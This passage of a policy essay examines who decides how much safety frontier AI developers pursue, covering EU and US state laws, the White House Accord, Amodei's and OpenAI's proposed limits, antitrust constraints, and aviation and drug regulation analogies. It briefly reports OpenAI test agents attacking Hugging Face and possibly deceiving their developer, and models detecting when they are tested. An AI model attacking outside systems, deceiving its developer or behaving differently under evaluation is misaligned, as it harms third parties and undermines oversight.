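Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company sets the schedule, defines adequate safety and decides when it has achieved it. But on 26 October, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it had recently postponed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so the company probably did move the date.

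Evaluators working inside the company could check more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-level access. thezvi argues that evaluators have received less in practice, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that outsiders can still learn a good deal when a company gives them access.

Even a perfectly verified pause does not show how much safety a developer would have chosen under other conditions. Anthropic chose a six-week delay amid fierce competition, public anger and proposed legislation. It might have chosen no delay under less public pressure, or six months under a common rule. OpenAI may have paused in August out of concern for strangers, fear of another embarrassing breach, or a wish to protect its own systems, and each motive would lead it to behave differently once public attention fades.

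Comparing companies does not solve the problem, because they differ in their models, finances and leaders as well as in how careful they are. Announced pauses are also a biased sample. A developer has reason to publicise a training run it delayed for safety, but little reason to mention one it considered delaying and then started on time. The pauses show that competition doesn't make restraint impossible, but they can't show that the restraint was enough, or that companies would maintain it for years at much greater cost.

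Better evidence could come from a rule that took effect on a known date and covered only some developers or models. If safety spending rose only where the rule applied, the increase would be a sign of how much safety work companies had been leaving undone.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45, but this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, before the shares began trading. The new essay also contained much else, including a proposed law that would slow Anthropic's competitors. If investors reacted to the essay at all, they could have liked the prospect of that law and still thought the delay would hurt the company.

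Other buyers were not reacting to the essay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The price had risen only about 7% in the morning. It was also unstable before then. In the 11 days since the company's listing, its valuation had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. To learn how investors value safety, researchers would need to study many such announcements from several listed developers and compare each share's movement with that of similar companies on the same day.

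## What laws and agreements take out of developers' hands

By early December 2026, frontier developers had to comply with laws in the European Union and California, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to explain their safety decisions but leave those decisions to the companies.

A city might regulate a restaurant in four ways. A disclosure law would require it to publish its hygiene rules, and an audit would check whether the kitchen follows them. A standard would set a requirement for the kitchen itself, such as a maximum fridge temperature. A permission requirement would keep the restaurant closed until an inspector approved it. A restaurant subject only to disclosure and audits can have lax rules as long as it is honest about them.

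### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a danger to people across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer doesn't need permission to continue, so it still decides how far to scale.

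Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. These duties set a vague standard, because the article doesn't define how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, sends them to the Commission's AI Office with a report on each model, and promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

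The developer therefore judges first whether its safety work is adequate, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to overrule it. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, so a fine alone might not deter a company that expected to gain several months' lead by ignoring the rules, but losing access to European customers would cost it far more.

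These powers mainly affect release. The Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could use an unreleased model in California to build its successor, largely outside the Commission's authority. Signatories to the code are expected to assess risks during development too, but the Commission has no general power to forbid a training run.

### California, New York and Illinois

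California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

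SB 53 makes a company legally responsible for following the framework it publishes, but the company writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in one document and accept legal responsibility only for more modest ones in another.

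The law's list of reportable incidents is also narrow. A developer has to report a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion a year.

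The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law, which leaves developers to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. Penalties in New York can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in New York's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish annual reports. It could gradually learn enough to challenge companies' judgements, though it can't order them to spend more on safety.

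In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He argues that transparency was the right approach at the time because legislators did not yet know how AI would cause harm, and might have required useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He expected disclosure to produce the evidence for stricter laws later. On this reasoning, the state laws should be judged by what regulators learn from them as well as by whether developers become more careful.

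California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state attorney general judge whether a developer was careful enough. These bodies would have certified models that met their standards. Certification was optional, but it would have given the developer a legal defence if someone later sued over an injury. The bill would have moved the definition of adequate safety outside the company without creating a large agency. However, certifiers might have competed for developers' business by being lenient, and the attorney general would have had to notice this before withdrawing a certifier's approval.

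### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Sam Altman says the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety.

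The controls are meant to make a company follow its own procedures, and the auditor can tell the board when it doesn't. But the Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that openly withdrew would break no law. A company that claimed to follow it while ignoring its terms might be accused of deceiving customers or investors.

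Amodei signed and welcomed the Accord, but he argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Blomquist and colleagues described this weakest-link problem, which also applies to developers that never signed.

The Trump administration has more influence over release than the Accord suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe government approval before release as the administration's approach in practice. But without a statute, a developer cannot be sure what it has to prove or how to appeal, and a later president could drop the practice.

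### Amodei's two plans

In June 2026, Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

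This plan would take part of the release decision away from the developer, but it doesn't settle who would bear the burden of proof. Amodei wrote that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer must show that a model is safe. But his summary of the proposal gives the government power to act when a model "is determined" to be too risky, which suggests that someone must show that it is dangerous. The difference would have mattered for GPT-6 Astra, because Apollo Research's tests were inconclusive.

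In June, Amodei thought that stricter controls might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but warned against getting ahead of the evidence. Five months later, he proposed controls on development itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* outlines the five parts of his November plan, which would apply only to frontier developers:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and reports of serious incidents.
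- **Mandatory tests and audits** by agencies or licensed third parties, with power for regulators to block training, internal use and release.
- **Outside evaluators** with access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- **A wait of 60 to 90 days** before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, which regulators could extend.
- **Capability thresholds** that no model may pass without matching improvements in safety.

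The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026).

A wait matters more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a fully automated developer needs ten days to build each new model. Without a wait, it could produce about 36 generations a year. If each model had to wait 90 days before building the next, a generation would take 100 days, and the developer could produce fewer than four a year. A 60-day wait would allow about five, and the 14 days that Anthropic is trying would allow about 15. A developer that needs six months for each model would be slowed much less.

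If the rule covered only models much more capable than the last one, a company could avoid the wait by building ten slightly better models in a row. A regulator could close this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. The plan also exempts safety work, much of which is hard to distinguish from capability research.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed cap would restrain them less each year. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but depend on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Amodei would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and doesn't suggest any values, so his plan leaves open how much safety the agency should require.

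thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would have much effect on a company determined to get around them. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can define a failure and act on it. The most important part of Amodei's plan is therefore the power to block. Evaluators could make that power more effective by telling the regulator what is happening inside the company. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access of this kind since mid-October.

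Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. SB 813 would have done roughly the opposite by making certification a defence. Amodei's proposal is weaker than Weil's strict liability, under which even a careful developer would have to pay for harm it caused.

### A shared limit on capability

On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI systems better. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, its log-perplexity is

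L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as this formula does, e^(−L) is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company had kept out of training. The formula converts these scores to averages of about 37% and 40%. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more such advances between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%) but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

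A limit on perplexity would affect the scale and pace of development long before release. Perplexity improves gradually during training, so a developer could stop a run before it crossed the limit. The measure also accounts for more efficient training, which a cap on computing power misses. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score, so a limit might take effect too late or hold back a harmless model.

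A more serious problem is that perplexity mainly measures pre-training. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, as thezvi points out, although post-training and better reasoning had made it far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. If developers could no longer improve a model's predictions, they would also have more reason to invest in post-training.

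Companies' scores for how well their models predict text are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and a model trained mostly on computer code will predict code better. An auditor could keep a secret collection of new texts, run every company's model on it, and divide each model's total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. The scores would then be more comparable, but they still would not measure how dangerous a model is.

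Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so that condition could have restricted OpenAI's own work if it had been in force.

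Their essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal also does not specify what progress in monitoring would allow developers to go further. Until someone settles these points, each company could decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

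The following table lists which of the four choices each measure would take from a developer, at least in part.

| Measure | What it demands | Choices it limits | Who judges whether safety is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure and a general standard | Release in the EU | The developer, then the Commission |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly disclosure | None directly | Mainly the developer |
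| SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification | None directly | Private certifiers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | None | The company's board and auditor |
| Federal review before release | Permission in practice, without a statute | Release | The administration |
| Amodei's June plan | Tests, with a power to block | Release | Government, using outside tests |
| Amodei's November plan | Tests, waits and thresholds | Scale, pace, internal use and release | A regulator |
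| OpenAI's shared limits | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | Scale and pace | Nobody named yet |

None of these measures requires developers to spend a minimum share of their budget on safety, so a developer that found cheap and effective safeguards could satisfy most of them while spending little. But no one outside the companies would be directly responsible for getting them to fund exploratory safety research.

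### Why developers cannot simply agree on a pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more and have less choice. An agreement between AI developers to train less capable models, or to delay training, could look similar to a court. Companies that break the law can face criminal fines, and anyone whose business or property they injure can sue for three times the damage.

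Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because antitrust law does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could instead argue that a common safety standard makes their products more trustworthy and so improves competition. That argument is more promising for shared tests than for an agreement to stop improving models.

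Government encouragement does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity. Similarly, signing an accord at the White House does not protect developers who then agree among themselves to limit the pace of development.

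Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If AI developers could coordinate freely, they might agree to delay safety tools that are expensive to adopt and present the agreement as caution.

Developers can still do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Each can publish its own pace of development and invite rivals to match it, as long as they do not agree to do so. They can lobby together for a law, since courts generally protect joint lobbying as political activity. They can set up a joint safety laboratory. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of such a venture against its harms, and limits damages if the companies notify the government. But the Act generally does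 not protect an agreement that restricts what the members research outside the venture, so it would not cover a promise to hold back capability research.

In September, Altman wrote that developers didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting to reassure the public, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His examples included independent auditors and safety cases, which are written arguments that a planned training run is safe enough. A company can adopt both on its own. But the shared limits that he and Brockman proposed in November would require developers to agree not to build something, so OpenAI may need an antitrust exemption for them.

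Congress could create an antitrust exemption for agreements that limit dangerous training. To protect customers, it could require regulatory approval for each agreement, ban discussion of prices, and have the exemption expire unless renewed. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. No one has tested whether a limit on AI training would qualify. If a regulator imposed the limit itself, companies would avoid the antitrust problem because they would be following a legal requirement instead of making an agreement with competitors.

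An exemption would make it legal for developers to agree to go slowly, but in Gan's model each one still gains by breaking the agreement, so it would also need inspections and penalties. The agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

### Congress and the president

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. Punto Informatico suggests that this makes an AI law more likely but notes that Trump can still veto it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a binding law needs either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

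InfoCom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might otherwise catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. If that preserved the American lead, developers would have more time to be careful. The argument depends on the controls working, and each month of delay in the United States would use up some of the lead.

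Supporters of regulation disagree about how far to go. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's plan would let developers reach the same level of capability, but more slowly and only if they met its safety requirements. A ban would take that choice away from both regulators and companies, but someone would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough for developers to know when to stop.

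A federal law could also weaken existing rules if it included preemption, which prevents states from making their own. If Congress required only a yearly safety report and barred states from regulating frontier models, developers would have fewer duties in California than they have now. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. thezvi agrees on frontier safety but would accept preemption on more ordinary matters such as content labels. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow, but no other American authority could act if Congress set the standard too low or failed to update it.

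### The channel between the United States and China

American law cannot control how fast Chinese developers move. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue.

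An incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. The first country's government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and help stop it, which might prevent retaliation. The channel might also spread information about failures that developers in both countries need to prevent. But the announcement set no limits on training and created no inspections.

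Altman has said that developers most clearly need the government's help with international coordination. The dialogue could be used to negotiate a common limit, but each country would need a way to check the other's training runs without exposing its own secrets. Amodei wants coordination on safety to continue alongside the export controls. China may be reluctant to accept a limit while the United States is trying to keep it behind, since a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead.

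## Arguments over who has the right to decide

China might reject an American limit on AI training even if its scientists thought the limit sensible, because China had no part in setting it. Critics of the AI companies similarly object that the people who would share the danger have no part in the companies' decisions. Evidence that developers choose wisely would not fully answer this objection, because the objection is about who has the right to choose.

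### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a dangerous model could affect.

The argument from consent holds that nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their agreement, and that frontier developers are imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it. On this view, developers are not entitled to decide alone how large the risk should be. Daily Maverick quotes Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, as saying that about six people are determining everyone's future without consent.

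Accepting a chatbot's terms of service does not give its developer the right to set the trade-off between capability and safety. As *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out, consent means little without a reasonable alternative, and users cannot consent on behalf of other people who are harmed. Someone who never uses AI could still catch a disease that a criminal designed with it.

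The best objection to a right to refuse is that it would give everyone a veto. One person could block a railway or a power station, and large projects would stop. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a weaker kind of consent, because the losing side still bears a risk it voted against. Democracies make decisions about many shared dangers this way, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil.

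Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as a patient who may die before AI helps find a cure. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to withhold a benefit, which gives some priority to those who object to the risk. But that priority would be hard to defend if the risk were tiny and the cure would save millions.

Someone with a right to a say in the risk does not necessarily have a right to choose the safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that the people most exposed to a danger are often not those responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers, for example, leave the design of aircraft to engineers and regulators.

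### Executives who answer to no voter

In an essay for TIME before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who runs a research centre on AI risks, argued that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether, when or how to build AI that could transform society. Their argument assumes that people with great power over the public should be accountable to the public. AI executives have such power but answer mainly to their companies' owners.

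Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, two former US regulators, make a similar case in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They want an expert federal agency to set rules for the companies' conduct, with penalties for breaking them.

One reply is that car company heads and central bankers are unelected too, but car companies must follow safety laws, and central bankers use powers that a legislature granted and can take back. The accountability argument therefore supports public limits on developers but doesn't imply that politicians should manage training runs. Bengio and Privitera themselves want democratic oversight of AI but not public access to its most dangerous forms.

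Altman told Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) objects to leaving that balance to executives like him. Almost every useful technology does some harm, as Altman says, but this doesn't establish who should decide how much harm is acceptable. Developers have done little to find out what the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and gave the company 0% on that criterion.

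### Judging one's own case

A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a lawsuit against it. By the same principle, a developer that profits from releasing a model should not be the final judge of whether the model is too dangerous for other people. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, applies this reasoning to the AI industry's offers to regulate itself. She recalls that Meta began overseeing its own conduct around 2018, and writes that jury trials later revealed it had hidden evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

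However, excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. Officials have interests too, such as winning elections or getting jobs in the industry later. The conflict of interest therefore justifies an outside check with the final say, but it doesn't justify ignoring what developers know.

Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House Accord falls short of this standard because it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

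### Knowledge and speed

In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), Jade Leung argues, by contrast, that companies should lead while the rules are taking shape. Leung says that making good rules for a new technology requires expertise, quick responses and international reach. Companies have all three, while governments often lack the expertise, move slowly and control only their own territory. In Leung's view, companies also have reasons to act in the public interest, including the threat of costly regulation, the risk of angering customers and their own dependence on a stable society.

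Her best example is DNA synthesis, in which companies make genetic material to order. American suppliers began screening orders for signs of malicious use before the government asked them to, and screening became US policy a couple of years later. But she does not think companies can govern AI alone. They can't pass laws, and outside organisations may be better at checking whether companies keep their promises.

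Two of the incentives she describes depend on people outside the company who can punish it. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* also argues that self-regulation works partly because companies want to avoid outside rules, although it says nobody in government is competent to write them. Both claims can be true, because the prospect of crude rules from an ignorant government can frighten companies, but only if they think the government might act.

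The nuclear industry shows how expert self-regulation can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits this system with improving both safety and economic performance. The article argues that the system worked because the industry supplied the best experts. However, the plants also needed federal licences, so the institute supplemented a public regulator rather than replacing it.

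### States that are slow, captured or racing

Governments can be slow to act. The Los Angeles Times notes that doctors identified black lung disease among coal miners in the mid-19th century, but the US government did not regulate the dust that causes it until 1969. Companies can also capture a government, getting it to serve their interests instead of the public's. Khan herself says that political donations have distorted Congress, that judges are too lenient towards companies, and that the executive branch has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests.

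On this view, a public body deserves authority only if it acts for the public, and today's bodies often do not. That is a good reason to doubt their decisions, but it does not give companies the right to decide, just as a corrupt court does not entitle a defendant to judge himself. Khan instead proposes enforcing existing laws on negligence and defective products, and having Congress consider mandatory tests and independent supervision.

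A government may also want less safety than the developers do, because it is seeking power for itself. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the case for racing, which assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that the first country to control it could dominate the others. On this argument, if an authoritarian rival is also racing, the United States should hurry and avoid rules that slow its developers. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the administration has publicly resisted an AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines, for fear of losing ground to China. But the administration does accept some limits, since concern about cyberattacks led it to intervene twice in summer 2026, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's.

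*Against racing to AGI* replies that racing isn't in a country's interest, because the winner would face many of the same catastrophic risks as everyone else. One of these is preventive war. If China believed America was about to gain lasting control over it, China would have reason to attack first. When such dangers are great enough, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and each country does better by holding back as long as the other does.

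Some people who favour racing also argue that safety researchers need more capable models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research too. A developer can avoid much of this problem by using a new model for safety research before starting on its successor, as Anthropic's 14-day rule allows.

*Against racing to AGI* concedes that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but it considers such certainty implausible and argues that cooperation and deterrence could change the rival's behaviour. This is a strong objection to assuming that a race is inevitable, but neither government can be confident that the other is holding back unless they can inspect each other's training runs. Even if racing served American interests, it would expose people in other countries to a danger they had not accepted. An elected government could choose to race, so public control doesn't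 guarantee caution.

### Rules that concentrate power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard opposes safety rules on model development, whoever writes them. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a computer that is useless for blackmail. Regulators trying to prevent all misuse would therefore have to limit most people to a restricted version. The few companies with full access, and the board that licensed them, would gain enormous power. Howard concludes that governments should regulate dangerous uses of AI and leave development open.

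Howard's argument depends on the claim that developing a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any customer was involved. Howard could count testing as use, but a rule that covered only commercial applications would not have applied to those tests. Open access is also hard to undo, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

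His warning about the licensing board is harder to dismiss. If one body can decide who may build the most powerful technology, companies and politicians will try to control that body. Published criteria, a right of appeal and fixed terms for members would limit its power, though a determined president might still undermine the board.

Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the leading companies form a "safety cartel". The companies have a commercial reason to want one. Mozilla estimated in a September report that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A certification process that cost every developer $50 million would barely affect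 a company with billions in revenue, but could stop a small competitor from releasing anything.

Von Thun doesn't oppose all safety rules. He points to the EU's AI Act as a way to involve people beyond the industry's biggest companies. Exempting small developers, as the California and New York laws do, would also help, but Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden.

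### Whether a selfish motive makes a proposal wrong

Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers had asked to slow down at a suspicious time, just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She and von Thun believe that the companies' safety concerns are also genuine.

A company's request for strict rules is weaker evidence of danger if the company has a selfish motive for making it. Suppose a company would ask for strict rules 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought serious danger was as likely as not should become 90% confident of it after hearing the request. If the rules would also shut out competitors, the company might ask 60% of the time even without serious danger. The same request should then raise that person's confidence only to 60%.

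The motive behind proposed rules does not determine whether they would work. A fire-extinguisher company profits from a law requiring extinguishers in hotels, but the law may still save lives. Assessing an AI proposal likewise requires asking what it would prevent, what it would cost and whom it would exclude. Suspicion about motive is most useful for finding details that could favour the proposer. Ramos, for example, asks who would select the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei wants inside AI companies.

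Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) discusses an international standards body that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in June. It calls the proposal self-serving but would accept it if governments and civil society had a role and the standards were enforceable. International bank capital standards work similarly, because national regulators enforce them.

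### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Aviation is a test case for a regulator relying on a manufacturer's knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

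In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. During development, Boeing had allowed the software to move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. A House transportation committee investigation also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency.

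Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid changes that would require more pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. This supports the argument that a company should not make the final decision in its own case, even when it has the best experts.

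But the FAA also made a serious mistake with information it had. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The crashes show how dangerous it is when a regulator can't tell that it is missing something important. They don't show that all delegation fails, because the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while air travel became much safer.

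Public safety targets did not prevent the crashes either. The usual limit for failures that would cause a crash was one per billion flight-hours. Boeing classified a malfunction of the software during normal flight as less serious, so the limit was about one per 100,000 flight-hours. A public limit achieves little if the company can decide how serious each failure is.

### Drugs and the cost of waiting

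The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates the opposite danger, that a regulator will be too cautious. In the early 1960s it refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Congress then required drug companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. Critics have long argued that the FDA became too slow, because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices people who die waiting for a good one. In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress often held hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but that he could not find one about its failure to approve a drug.

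In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. In a 2008 study, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On the least favourable of these estimates, patients still gained about 84,000 years of life.

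The episode shows that excessive caution can kill, and that a public authority can become faster without giving up its power to refuse approval. People harmed by delay can also influence a regulator when they organise, as AIDS patients did in the late 1980s. However, the episode does not show that AI regulators should aim for the same speed. Doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug, which mostly harms people who took it, but the release of a dangerous AI model may be irreversible and could harm people anywhere.

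An AI regulator might also face the opposite pressure, to allow too much risk. AI companies can complain about a delay, and a president who wants to beat China may take their side, but the people a future disaster might kill can't complain about the decision that allowed it. A regulator could reduce both biases by publishing its estimates of the losses a delay would cause and the harm it might prevent.

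### Dividing the decision

One compromise is for a public body to decide how much risk is tolerable and for developers to decide how to stay below that limit. This would give the public a say without requiring officials to design models. Aviation and nuclear power already have such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

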